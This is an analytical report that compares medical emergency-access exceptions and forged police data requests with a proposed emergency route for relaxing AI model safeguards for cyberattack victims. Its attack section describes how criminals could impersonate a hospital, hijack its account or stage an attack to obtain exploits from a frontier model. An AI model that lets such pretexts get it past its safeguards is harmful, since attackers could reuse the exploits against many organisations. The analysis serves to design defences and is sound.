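On 27 August 2025, the FDA revoked the authorizations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. It cited widespread immunity and its new approvals of vaccines for people aged 65 and over and for younger people at high risk, and said that safety concerns were not the reason. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the new approvals started at six months of age for Moderna, five years for Pfizer and twelve for Novavax. They did not cover everyone in the age groups the authorizations had served. The FDA can therefore end an authorization without an approved replacement for every user.

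In June 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. signed an order ending all four COVID-19 declarations after a notice period. Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) lists the dates.

| Products covered | Declaration took effect | Declaration ends |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 4 February 2020 | 26 December 2026 |
| Respirators and similar protection | 2 March 2020 | 26 December 2026 |
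| Other medical devices | 24 March 2020 | 26 December 2026 |
| Drugs and biological products | 27 March 2020 | 29 June 2027 |

Kennedy's order described emergency powers as "temporary and targeted", RAPS reported. By the end date, the declaration for tests will have lasted almost seven years, including more than three and a half after the public health emergency expired. To keep selling their products, manufacturers must get ordinary approval. The antiviral Paxlovid, for example, is approved for certain adults but still relies on an emergency authorization for adolescents, according to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page.

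Some authorisations have lasted more than a decade and show no sign of ending. In July 2026, the FDA's list of current authorisations still included a test for H7N9 bird flu from April 2013, another for the MERS coronavirus from June 2013 and several for Ebola from 2014. Keeping them may be justified, because these diseases could return and a company may see little profit in seeking full approval for a test that few people buy. In 2024 the health secretary widened the finding behind the bird flu tests to cover other flu viruses that could cause a pandemic.

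## When did fast access to drugs go wrong?

Fast access to unproven medical products has gone wrong in at least five ways. Regulators have acted on weak evidence, politicians have pressured them, and businesses have profited from products nobody had properly checked. Some exceptions have become the normal way to get a treatment, and others have become overwhelmed when too many people asked at once. Four of the six cases below date from 2020, when patients were dying of COVID-19 and doctors had no proven treatment, so officials often had to choose between acting on poor evidence and doing nothing.

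| Case | Main failure | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | Weak evidence and political pressure | 11 weeks from authorization to revocation |
| Convalescent plasma | An exception that became the normal route, political pressure | A day for a false claim about its benefit, over six months for a large trial's result |
| Antibody tests | Weak evidence, commercial exploitation | Seven weeks |
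| Burzynski clinic | An exception that became the normal route, commercial exploitation | About 16 years before the FDA's 2012 hold |
| Remdesivir | Overload | Almost six weeks until a general authorization |
| Right to Try Act | None of the five: it removed a check that blocked few patients | Still in force |

### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised two old malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for emergency use against COVID-19. The authorisation covered supplies from the national stockpile and allowed their use only in hospital patients who could not join a trial.

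The evidence was thin. The FDA's later memo revoking the authorization lists laboratory studies in which the drugs acted against the virus, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and a French study of 20 patients. Virus levels fell faster in the French patients than in untreated patients, but the researchers had not assigned the treatment at random.

There was still a reasonable case for the decision. Doctors knew the drugs' side effects from long use, Chinese and Korean guidelines reportedly recommended them, and many American doctors were already prescribing them. The authorization may also have prevented looser access. Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that develops and buys emergency medicines, says the health department's top lawyer told him on 23 March to make the drugs widely available through expanded access. According to BioPharma Dive,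 Bright says he pushed for an emergency authorization instead because it could restrict the drugs to hospitals. The department replied, according to WHYY's *Whistleblower*, that Bright himself had requested the authorization. Both accounts could be true, since he could have requested it to avoid wider access.

In May, the FDA's pharmacologists rechecked the laboratory studies that the agency had relied on in March. They found that the authorised doses would leave too little free drug in the lungs to stop the virus, and that a dose large enough to do so would be too toxic. A more careful review in March might have caught this.

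The decisive evidence came from Oxford University's RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned British hospital patients to usual care or one of several treatments. Within 28 days, 421 of the 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died (27.0%), compared with 790 of the 3,155 on usual care (25.0%), according to *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a review of the research. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial did not prove that the drug killed people, but it showed that the drug was very unlikely to reduce deaths by a useful amount. The investigators announced on 5 June that they were closing the hydroxychloroquine part of the trial. The FDA received their preliminary figures on 10 June and revoked the authorization on 15 June.

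It's hard to say how much harm the authorization did. In one group of 1,376 New York City inpatients in March and April, 59% received hydroxychloroquine, according to *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*. But the drug was already on sale for other diseases, so doctors could prescribe it for COVID-19 without the authorization. By early May, the FDA had found 109 reports of serious heart problems in COVID-19 patients who took hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, 25 of them fatal. Most of these patients were also taking another drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Of the 385 reports of side effects of any kind, only five mentioned use under the authorization.

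The authorization made hospitals responsible for reporting what happened to each patient, but the reports were little help. By late May, the government had sent about 2.4 million week-long courses from the stockpile to state and local authorities and had received reports on 1,763 patients. Nobody knew how many courses had reached hospitals, so the share of patients with a report is unknown. Nearly a third of those 1,763 patients had died, but without a comparison group the FDA could not tell whether the drug had made any difference.

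Political pressure is easier to document after the revocation than before it. President Trump said on 19 March that the drug "could be a game changer", and two days later called for its immediate use, but this doesn't prove that the pressure produced the authorization. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, then under Democratic control, later obtained emails showing that Steven Hatfill, a volunteer adviser in the White House, drafted a new request for authorization and passed it to a Michigan hospital system to submit as its own. The FDA denied the request in August. FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn told the subcommittee that pressure from White House adviser Peter Navarro over the drug had been inappropriate. The subcommittee was investigating its political opponents, but the emails and Hahn's testimony are direct evidence.

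### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it contains their antibodies. In late March 2020, American doctors began requesting it for COVID-19 patients through the emergency single-patient route. One New York institution submitted 45 requests in two weeks, and the FDA approved them all. Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* that this took a lot of work for both the institution and the FDA.

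The Mayo Clinic, a large nonprofit hospital group, therefore started a national expanded-access programme on 3 April. Any licensed doctor could join, one ethics board covered every hospital, and the programme was open to every adult in hospital who had severe COVID-19 or was at high risk of it. The organisers planned for 5,000 patients but had enrolled 105,717 by 23 August, of whom about 95,000 received plasma.

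The programme succeeded in distributing plasma. It reached all 50 states, including places with no COVID-19 trials, and 37% of its patients were Hispanic. Fewer than 1% of patients had serious side effects. About a quarter died within 30 days, but every patient was supposed to get plasma, so there was no untreated group to compare them with and no way to tell whether plasma saved anyone.

Michael Joyner, who led the programme, said in Mayo Clinic's *Expanded Access Program for Convalescent Plasma discontinues enrollment* that it was "never intended to be a randomized clinical trial". That defence is fair for the original plan of 5,000 patients, but weaker for a programme twenty times as large. The RECOVERY trial later tested plasma on more than 11,000 patients, about an eighth of the number who received it through Mayo. Britain's national health service probably made that trial easier to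 organise, and not all of America's overstretched hospitals could have taken part in one. But randomising even a fraction of Mayo's patients could have shown much sooner whether plasma worked.

The FDA issued an emergency authorization for plasma on 23 August, the day before the Republican National Convention. Officials at the National Institutes of Health had objected that the evidence was too weak, and Trump had accused the FDA of stalling for political reasons. The authorization itself was defensible, because plasma had a good safety record and the law required only that it "may be effective".

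Reichmann and Perrone (2020), in *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on coronavirus*, report that Hahn, the FDA commissioner, echoed Trump in saying that plasma would save 35 more of every 100 COVID-19 patients. This overstated the benefit, because the 35% figure was a relative reduction in deaths. If 20 of every 100 patients would otherwise die, a 35% relative reduction saves seven of them.

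Scientists and former FDA officials objected at once, and Hahn apologised publicly the next day. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, he did not clear the apology through the administration's normal channels, and neither Trump nor the health secretary ever corrected their statements. Hahn's apology also left out a more serious problem, which was that the Mayo data compared patients who got plasma rich in antibodies with patients who got weaker plasma. Even if worded correctly, the 35% figure would not have measured the benefit of plasma over no plasma.

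The authorization made the exception permanent in practice. Doctors no longer needed the Mayo programme, which stopped enrolling patients, and some scientists feared that trials would become harder to complete. RECOVERY's result came out on 10 March 2021, more than six months after the authorization, and showed that plasma had not improved survival. Six days later, the safety board of another trial recommended stopping that trial because it was so unlikely to succeed, according to *A randomized placebo-controlled trial of convalescent plasma for adults hospitalized with COVID-19*. The FDA had by then restricted the authorization to plasma with high antibody levels, and in December 2021 it narrowed it further to patients with weakened immune systems.

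### Antibody tests

An antibody test looks for signs of a past infection. On 16 March 2020, the FDA began letting companies sell coronavirus antibody tests without authorization if they had checked the tests themselves, notified the agency, and stated on the label that the FDA had not reviewed them.

The FDA's strict rules had just contributed to the shortage of diagnostic tests in February, so the agency understandably wanted to avoid another delay. Antibody tests also seemed less risky, because doctors were not supposed to use them alone to diagnose a current infection. Researchers needed them to estimate how far the virus had spread.

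Many companies soon began selling tests. Some tests were inaccurate, and some sellers falsely advertised theirs as FDA-approved. Government and university laboratories exposed the inaccuracies by checking the tests independently. On 4 May, seven weeks after opening the market, the FDA told manufacturers to apply for authorization within ten business days and set minimum standards for accuracy. It later published a list of tests that companies should no longer distribute.

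Accuracy mattered because few people had been infected. The new standards required a test to detect 90% of past infections and to come back negative for 95% of people who had never been infected. If 5% of people have had the virus, more than half of the positive results from a test that only just meets those standards are wrong. With a worse test, far more people could wrongly think they were immune.

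### The Burzynski clinic

Stanislaw Burzynski, a doctor in Houston, began treating cancer patients in the 1970s with drugs he called antineoplastons, which he first extracted from blood and urine. From the mid-1990s, the FDA let him give them to patients in dozens of clinical trials. One trial enrolled patients he was already treating, who had many different kinds of cancer. The clinic also got permission to treat individual patients who didn't qualify for a trial.

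These trials became a way to run a clinic rather than to find out whether the drugs worked. Families often paid tens of thousands of dollars for treatment. The FDA never approved the drugs, and no randomised trial has shown that they work.

The FDA had some reason to keep allowing the treatment. Many of the patients were children with brain tumours that no approved drug could cure. Some families believed Burzynski had saved a child's life and lobbied Congress and the FDA for access. A federal prosecution had also ended in 1997 without a conviction. An official who refused a request would have had to face a dying child's parents, while the harm from allowing the treatment was harder to see.

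In 2012, a six-year-old boy died after the sodium in his blood rose to a dangerous level, a known risk of the treatment. His death finally led the FDA to stop the trials from enrolling new children that summer, and it extended the hold to adults in early 2013. Its inspectors then found that the clinic had recorded some patients' results inaccurately. The agency relaxed its restrictions in 2014 under pressure from families.

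Each exception could look reasonable when the FDA considered it alone. But years of exceptions had together produced no reliable evidence that the drugs worked, which was a warning sign.

### Remdesivir

Remdesivir was an unapproved antiviral that its maker, Gilead, had already tested against Ebola. Early in the pandemic, doctors could ask the company for it one patient at a time. On 22 March 2020, Gilead stopped accepting most new individual requests because it could not keep up. It still accepted requests for pregnant women and for children with severe disease, and said it would move other patients into programmes that let a hospital treat many people under one approval.

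Gilead announced this failure itself. The pause must have been frightening for families whose doctors were about to apply. But Gilead had a limited supply, and staff handling hundreds of separate applications couldn't use that time to set up a faster system. Continuing to take separate applications would also have favoured patients whose doctors knew how to apply and did so first.

Doctors also learned little about remdesivir from the individual route. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* (Cassidy, Dever and colleagues, 2020) discusses Gilead's early study of 53 patients who received the drug this way. Of these patients, 36 improved and seven died, but the study had no control group and did not explain how Gilead chose the patients or how many others had asked for the drug. A placebo-controlled trial soon provided better evidence. At the end of April, its organisers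 announced that remdesivir shortened recovery from about 15 days to 11, and on 1 May the FDA issued an emergency authorization.

An AI company could face the same problem if attackers exploited a flaw in widely used software and thousands of organisations asked for emergency access on the same day. Reviewing each request carefully would then take longest when the most victims needed access.

### Right to Try

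The federal Right to Try Act, which Trump signed on 30 May 2018, lets some patients take an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission. The patient must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted the approved treatments, and be unable to join a trial. The manufacturer must still be developing the drug, and the FDA must not have put its trials on hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*.

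The Right to Try law removed the need for FDA permission, which was blocking very few people. The FDA still approved 99% of single-patient requests in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, according to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026). Manufacturers refuse more often, and the law left them free to do so. Supporters argued that a dying patient should be free to take a risk without asking a government agency. That argument is serious, particularly when the patient understands the risk and has no better option.

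Official figures show little use of the Right to Try law. Manufacturers reported supplying 12 drugs under it from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024, according to the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*. One drug may have gone to many patients, but the FDA does not publish the number of patients, so nobody can check Trump's repeated claim that the law has saved thousands of lives. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 14% had tried to use Right to Try and 46% had tried to use expanded access.

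Large manufacturers have reasons to prefer the FDA's involvement. They will need its approval later, and the agency may know of a danger through confidential data on other patients. Johnson & Johnson, for example, requires FDA oversight for this reason. In the Cato Institute's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*, Jeffrey Singer, who supports the right-to-try law, calls its record "far thinner than the rhetoric".

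Singer still credits the campaign with making patients more aware of expanded access and pushing the FDA to simplify its application. The timing partly supports him, since the FDA introduced its shorter form in 2016, after many states had begun passing their own laws but before the federal law passed.

The law also makes it harder to learn from the patients who do use it, because it limits how the FDA can use data on their outcomes. The FDA's summary shows that the agency used no such data in reviewing any of the 21 drugs.

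Right to Try did not cause a disaster, and it had little effect because manufacturers could still refuse to provide a drug. It is a poor model for AI because, if an AI company waived its own check, nobody else would screen applicants for access to the model.

### Which safeguards worked?

Randomised trials did the most to correct mistakes about treatments. They could show that a drug wasn't working while doctors and politicians were still convinced it was. A hospital under cyberattack can't wait for a trial, but an AI company could run one in advance using records of past incidents, giving some responders a model with relaxed safeguards and others the ordinary model.

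Outside experts caught false claims fastest. They forced Hahn's apology within a day and exposed bad antibody tests within weeks, because they could examine the evidence or buy the product. They would find it much harder to check an emergency grant of AI access that only the company and the victim knew about.

Publishing its advice also protected the FDA from political pressure. In September 2020, the White House held up guidance that asked vaccine makers for about two months of safety data after the final dose. Waiting for that data would have pushed any authorization past the November election. On 6 October, the FDA published the same advice in an appendix to briefing papers for its expert advisers. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, the White House approved the formal guidance later that day.

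Reports from users were much less reliable. Overworked hospital staff reported few hydroxychloroquine outcomes even though the authorization required them to, and incident responders would probably be no more diligent during an attack. An AI company can record every request automatically, but its records would show only what a responder asked and what the model answered, not whether the answer helped the victim or reached someone else.

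## How could an attacker get in through an emergency exception?

An attacker could pose as a company under attack, take over a real victim's account, or stage an attack to qualify for help. Dishonest or careless people already misuse three similar exceptions: emergency police requests for customer data, emergency access to hospital records, and telephone prescriptions for controlled drugs. These are better guides than expanded access and emergency use authorization, because patients seldom fake an illness to harm strangers. The three exceptions suggest that an AI company could tolerate some false requests if each grant allowed little harm, but would have to be almost certain about an applicant before granting broad access.

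### Where the drug comparison breaks down

When a doctor phones the FDA about a dying patient, the patient almost certainly exists, because the hospital has records and a doctor who lied would risk losing a medical licence. Even at the Burzynski clinic, which turned an exception into a business, the people at risk were its own patients.

A ransomware gang that wants an exploit the ordinary model refuses to write could claim to be a small clinic under attack. A clinic's legal name and address are easy to find, so correct answers on a form would be little proof that the request came from the clinic.

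If the gang has already broken into a hospital, it can apply in the hospital's name, and most of what it says will be true because the hospital exists and is under attack. The request may come from the hospital's real account, and the gang may know how the response is going. Microsoft wrote that LAPSUS$, a group that hacked and extorted large technology companies, had joined its victims' crisis calls, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022). Physical security keys make accounts harder to take over, but an intruder could also wait for the hospital to get access and then steal its credentials, as somebody stole API keys from OpenCode.

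A gang could also infect one of its own servers and ask for help investigating. The logs and malware would be genuine, and attackers can supply them more easily than anyone else, so proof of an attack is weak evidence of good intentions.

An exploit can also be reused, unlike a dose of a drug. It works on every system with the same flaw, and the gang keeps it after the emergency access ends.

### Forged emergency requests from the police

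US police normally need a warrant or subpoena to get a customer's data from a technology company. If somebody may be about to die or suffer serious harm, police can send an emergency data request instead. The officer attests to the danger, and the company can release the data without seeing a court document.

In March 2022, KrebsOnSecurity reported that criminals were sending false emergency requests from police and government email accounts they had broken into. The chat platform Discord confirmed that it had complied with such requests. It had checked that they came from a genuine police account, but a criminal was using the account. Apple and Meta had also complied with false requests, according to a Bloomberg report that KrebsOnSecurity cited two days later.

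The United States has about 18,000 police organisations, and companies have no complete list of the officers who may make these requests. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told KrebsOnSecurity that even with a list, the system would be "only as secure as the least secure individual police officer email account". Verifying requesters would be harder for an AI company, because far more organisations could suffer a cyberattack than could send a police request, and an organisation's accounts are least trustworthy when it needs emergency help.

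Most companies grant most emergency requests. In April 2022, KrebsOnSecurity collected figures from their transparency reports.

| Company | Period | Emergency requests | Share that produced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Second half of 2021 | About 35,000 | About 91% |
| Meta | First half of 2021 | 21,700 | Almost 80% |
| AT&T | Second half of 2021 | Nearly 19,000 | About 95% |
| Snapchat (US requests) | Second half of 2021 | 2,085 | 59% |
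| Apple | Second half of 2020 | 1,162 | 93% (all of 2020) |

Like the FDA's 99%, these rates don't show how good the checks are. None of the companies published how many requests were false, and Snapchat's lower rate could mean stricter checks or more requests about accounts with no useful data. The companies were also under pressure to comply. Verizon was getting about 190 emergency requests a day, and someone could die if it wrongly refused one. AI companies currently have more reason to refuse, but a public promise to help hospitals in an emergency would put them under some of the same pressure.

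The harm from a false request can be severe. 404 Media reports that Verizon gave a victim's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who posed as a police officer, using an email address that was clearly not a government one. The victim had no say in Verizon's decision. The man threatened the victim, then drove, armed with a knife, to where he believed the victim lived. It isn't clear that he used the emergency procedure.

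The problem continued after companies knew about it. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals had been posting about the method more often since August of that year. It explained that criminals use urgency to make companies skip their usual analysis. PayPal refused one false request, which claimed to concern child trafficking and included a case number and a legal code. The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent.

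Criminals also sell false requests to each other. In 2021, one seller asked $100 to $250 per request. By 2024, another asked $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024). The increase may mean that companies had become harder to deceive, though two sellers' asking prices are weak evidence. Even the higher price would hardly deter a gang that hoped to extort a hospital.

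Kodex runs portals through which police send requests to technology companies. It rates requesters on their past record and warns its clients about suspicious ones, so a criminal who deceives one company has more trouble deceiving the next. In about a year to November 2024, Kodex processed 1,597 emergency requests, and 485 (30%) failed a second round of checks. Some of the 485 may have been genuine requests that Kodex couldn't confirm, but the figure still suggests that false requests can make up much more than a few per cent of the total.

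A rating system would suit incident response firms, which could build up a record by responding to many attacks, but it would do little for a hospital making its first request. Donahue also warns that an impostor may begin with a modest request to gain a company's trust, so a short record of good behaviour is weak evidence that a requester is genuine.

Portals can also let impostors in. In September 2025, Google confirmed that criminals had created a fake account in the system it uses to receive police requests (Paganini, 2025, *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*). Google shut the account down, and the criminals accessed no user data, according to TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal*. Google's approval process had failed, but this apparently did little damage because an account alone was not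 enough to get data.

Fear of prosecution probably keeps some criminals away. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told KrebsOnSecurity in 2022 that most criminal hackers thought false police requests were too risky. In March 2023, prosecutors charged two men with breaking into a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) portal. They allegedly belonged to a group that used false emergency requests to threaten and extort people, according to KrebsOnSecurity. But an AI company can't count on fear of prosecution to deter a gang in a country that won't prosecute it.

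### Emergency access to hospital records

Many hospitals let staff override the limits on which patient records they can open. A doctor with an unconscious patient from another department can "break the glass", as with a fire alarm, by giving a reason and opening the record immediately. The hospital can check the log later. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that hospitals need this because care is too unpredictable for strict rules and because access to information matters more than privacy in a crisis.

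The person using an emergency exception is normally a real employee, so the risk is that someone with a genuine account uses it when there is no emergency. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital system and concluded that staff used its exceptions too often for them to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, reports that staff in one Norwegian study opened about half of some 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and that about 45% of users did this.

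Most of these people were probably doing their jobs, and used the exception because their ordinary permissions didn't match the way they worked. But such frequent use makes real misuse much harder to find. Rostad and Edsberg found the log too large, and many of the stated reasons too uninformative, for anyone to audit it for misuse. The more informative reasons did help show which needs the hospital should meet through ordinary access.

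Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, found similar problems at four large hospital trusts in 2014. Its report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, describes two kinds of exception. "Actualised" access covers patients outside an employee's normal list, such as those who have gone home. True emergency access can cover every patient, including those in psychiatric care. Both required a reason, but the software accepted any word or character.

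Oslo University Hospital had more than 100 million record look-ups a year. The University Hospital of North Norway carried out 45 log checks in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim carried out about ten a year. All four hospital trusts admitted that their methods were unsuited to finding employees who snooped. At St. Olavs, the cases discovered began with specific suspicions or tips from patients. The victim of an AI-assisted attack would have no comparable log to check, and might never suspect that an emergency grant was involved.

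Checking is more practical when an exception is rarely used. The Bergen trust gave true emergency access mainly to doctors and reviewed the log of that access every month, though it checked other access only sporadically. Oslo and St. Olavs did not use true emergency access, which suggests that the milder exception, along with broad ordinary permissions, met most of their needs.

The auditors also found that in North Norway, when one employee used actualised access, the record opened to other staff for 24 hours, including people with no part in the patient's care. At two of the trusts, employees had borrowed each other's logins. An AI company that relaxed safeguards for a hospital's whole account could similarly give access unintentionally to everyone who uses it, possibly including the intruder.

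An AI emergency route could fall into routine use in the same way. If filters keep interrupting ordinary malware analysis and an emergency request is the quickest way around them, honest responders will start declaring emergencies for routine work. The company would then have to find a few attackers' requests among thousands of harmless but unjustified ones. Giving defenders better ordinary access would therefore make the emergency route safer.

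### Telephone prescriptions for controlled drugs

One part of US drug law is written on the assumption that people will lie. Schedule II drugs, which include oxycodone and fentanyl, have medical uses but a high risk of abuse, and people fake pain or forge prescriptions to get them. A pharmacist normally needs a signed prescription before supplying these drugs, but in an emergency, federal rule 21 CFR 1306.11(d) lets a doctor authorise them by telephone.

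According to a summary of the rules on Skyscape, a medical reference service, an emergency means that the patient needs the drug immediately, no appropriate alternative is available, and the doctor can't reasonably provide a written prescription first. The pharmacist can supply only enough for the emergency period and must write the order down at once. PharMerica's *Emergency CII Controlled Substance Dispensing* (2024) explains that a pharmacist who doesn't know the doctor must make a reasonable effort to confirm that the call came from a registered prescriber, for example by calling back.

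The doctor then has seven days to provide a signed prescription, according to the Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *Emergency Dispensing of Schedule II Medications* (2017). Some states set shorter deadlines, such as 72 hours in Connecticut, according to the State of Connecticut's *Are oral prescriptions for controlled substances still permitted for Schedule II medications?*. If the prescription doesn't arrive, the pharmacist must tell the DEA or lose the legal authority for having supplied the drug without a signed prescription.

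The pharmacy rules are a better model for AI than expanded access in that they limit the damage when the check fails. A caller who fools the pharmacist gets only a small supply, and the pharmacist soon discovers the lie when no prescription arrives. The pharmacist also has a strong reason to follow up on missing paperwork, whereas almost nobody at the Norwegian hospitals was looking at the logs. But we can't tell from the rules how many false calls succeed or how carefully busy pharmacists follow the rules.

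Two features of the rules for prescription drugs would be hard to copy. Incident responders have no register like the one for prescribers. A limit on quantity works for drugs because pills run out, but an attacker who gets one working exploit in the first hour doesn't need any more access. Limiting time or the number of requests would therefore achieve much less than limiting what the model will do.

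### How many false requests would succeed?

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI company gets 1,000 emergency requests in a year, 20 of them false. Its checks pass 98% of the genuine requests and 5% of the false ones. The company therefore approves about 960 genuine requests and one false one, so about one grant in 960 goes to an attacker.

That assumes attackers don't respond to the new opportunity. Suppose they learn what the company asks for and whom it trusts. They now send 200 of the 1,000 requests, and 30% of theirs pass.

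| | Few attackers | Attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine requests | 980 | 800 |
| False requests | 20 | 200 |
| Genuine requests approved (98%) | 960 | 784 |
| False requests approved (5%, then 30%) | 1 | 60 |
| Share of grants that go to attackers | 0.1% | 7.1% |

The company treats genuine victims as it did before, but one grant in 14 now goes to an attacker. The increase depends on both the number of attacker requests and how often they pass. If attackers sent 200 requests but still passed only 5% of the time, about 1.3% of grants would go to them. If they sent 20 and passed 30% of the time, the share would be 0.6%.

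Assuming that 20% of requests are false is reasonable given Kodex's figures. If 30% of requests were false, and 30% of those were approved, attackers would get nearly 12% of the grants. Kodex may be a poor guide, because police requests give direct access to personal data that criminals want, while criminals who want hacking help can get it elsewhere.

The checks also turn away people who need help. In the first case, the company refuses about 20 genuine victims and 19 attackers, so about half of its refusals are mistakes. If it made the checks stricter to catch the one attacker who got through, it would probably refuse more victims.

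### How sure does the company need to be?

Whether 7% is acceptable depends on how the harm from a bad grant compares with the benefit from a proper one. Let *p* be the chance that a request is genuine, given what the company's checks found. Let *B* be the benefit of helping a real victim and *H* the harm of helping an attacker, and count a refusal as zero.

If the company approves the request, it can expect a benefit of *pB* and a harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. It should approve if the benefit is larger:

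*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *H*, and therefore:

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose an attacker with full access to the model could do 50 times as much harm as the same access would prevent for a victim. The company should then approve a request only if *p*, the probability that it is genuine, exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. When there are few attackers, 99.9% of the requests that pass the company's checks are genuine, so it can approve them. Once attackers adapt, only 92.9% are genuine, so it should not approve them.

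Suppose the company restricts the model, for example by letting it analyse an existing attack but not write a new exploit, and this cuts *H* to 4 times *B*. The threshold falls to 4/5, or 80%. The company can then approve the same requests after the same imperfect checks, even though attackers still get 60 of the grants.

If the benefit to one real victim counts as one unit, the company does 784 units of good and 3,000 of harm with broad access and adapted attackers. Narrow access reduces the harm to 240 units and leaves the good unchanged.

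Narrow access will usually also help victims less. If it halved the benefit and left the harm at 240 units, the threshold would rise to 89%. The emergency route would still do more good than harm, but by a much smaller margin, 392 units to 240. A restriction is worthwhile when it removes more of what attackers want than of what responders need. This is probably easy for log analysis and very hard when a responder has to write an exploit to test a repair.

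The threshold also applies to each request, not to the average. An established response firm might have a 99.9% chance of being genuine, while an unknown clinic has a 75% chance. If the company approved everyone because the average was above 80%, it would wrongly approve the clinic, which falls below the threshold. It could offer the clinic narrower access instead.

### What the model leaves out

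Nobody knows the real values of *B* and *H*, so a ratio of 50 is a guess. An average also doesn't show the worst cases. Most bad grants might achieve nothing, while one helps an attacker shut down several hospitals. A company whose priority is avoiding a disaster would want more certainty than the formula requires.

Help loses value while the victim waits for a check. If a day's delay halves the benefit and the harm stays at 4 times the original benefit, the threshold rises from 80% to 89%. A slow check is therefore worth making only if the company learns enough from it to make up for the delay.

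*H* should include only the extra harm the grant makes possible. An attacker who can already run a good open-weight model gains little from help with reading logs. The gain is larger for advanced exploits, where the best closed models had a clear lead in the summer of 2026. *B* needs the same adjustment, since a hospital that can use an open-weight model the same night loses less if the company refuses its request. As open-weight models improve, emergency access will probably matter less to both attackers and hospitals.

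The calculation also treats requests as independent, but attackers learn from each other. Someone who finds a story that works will use it again or sell it, as criminals did with false police requests. The 60 bad grants could therefore all come from one weakness in the checks. An emergency route that approves attackers will also attract more of them, so the number of false requests depends partly on the company's own decisions.

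Finally, the company can't observe *p* directly, because it can count only the false requests it catches. Discord's check appeared to have worked until Discord learned that a criminal controlled the police account. Similarly, a year of apparently clean grants at an AI company might mean either that no attackers had got through or that nobody had noticed them.

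## What would a safe emergency procedure look like, step by step?

A safe procedure would let a victim organisation use a strong model to analyse an attack within about an hour, once the AI company had phoned someone there on a number it had before the attack. It would not let the victim create new exploits, because an impostor could keep and reuse them. If one flaw threatened thousands of organisations, the company would make a single decision to offer narrower help to all of them. No AI company is known to run a scheme like this. The design below is original and untested, and draws on evidence about drug law, police data requests, hospital records and existing access programmes.

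### What others have proposed

Published proposals for emergency access are brief. The most explicit is one sentence in *When a frontier AI model breaks the law, who is accountable*, a blog post by the security company Forescout. It recommends time-limited, fully logged "break-glass access" for authorised incident responders when ordinary safeguards would block urgent defensive work. The post also recommends faster vetting, access through approved security firms, and legal protection for people who analyse malicious material. It doesn't explain who would count as authorised or how anyone would check this at night. It does argue that reading evidence should not carry the same permissions as running exploits, using credentials or changing infrastructure.

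*Asymmetry by Design* describes a more general version called "conditional capability extension". A defender asks for a specific ability that the developer normally restricts, and the developer grants it after judging the purpose, possibly with extra monitoring. Access could end when the job is done, for example when the defender has patched a particular flaw. An independent body could do the vetting if the defender competes with the developer. The idea would suit emergencies, but the paper's version seems meant for planned work and sets no deadlines for a decision.

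*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a way to grant partial access. An automated classifier sorts the model's outputs into risk categories, and the system then checks whether the user has the verification each category requires. A responder with modest proof of identity could therefore get answers in some categories but not others.

The AI companies have not promised emergency access. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter on cyber defence. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the letter called on AI companies to give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents. But the text in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks the companies only for "responsible model access", with funding, training and hands-on support, and asks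 governments to speed up trusted-access programmes. It doesn't mention special access during an attack. Axios also notes that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines.

### Two routes

The single-incident route resembles expanded access because each victim makes its own request. Under the declared route, one finding covers a whole class of users, as with an emergency use authorization.

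| | Single-incident route | Declared route |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An intruder is active or may still be inside, safeguards have blocked a specific task, and normal vetting would take too long | One flaw or campaign threatens many organisations, and attackers have a working method or probably soon will |
| Minimum checks | A named responder, proof of control over the affected systems, a call to a contact known before the attack, and a sponsor if one exists | One check of the evidence for the emergency, then proof from each user of control over the system in question |
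| Scope | Analysis of material from this attack, for named people in a separate workspace | A published list of defensive tasks that concern this flaw or campaign |
| Expiry | 72 hours | Seven days |
| Logging | Every request and answer, in a record that the responder can't alter | The same, plus public totals of users and suspected misuse |
| Renewal | Once, for up to 72 hours, after a second call | A week at a time, with new evidence and published reasons |
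| Revocation | At once if the known contact disowns the request, a login leaks, or a user keeps trying forbidden work | At once for a suspect user, and for everyone if the help proves useful to attackers |
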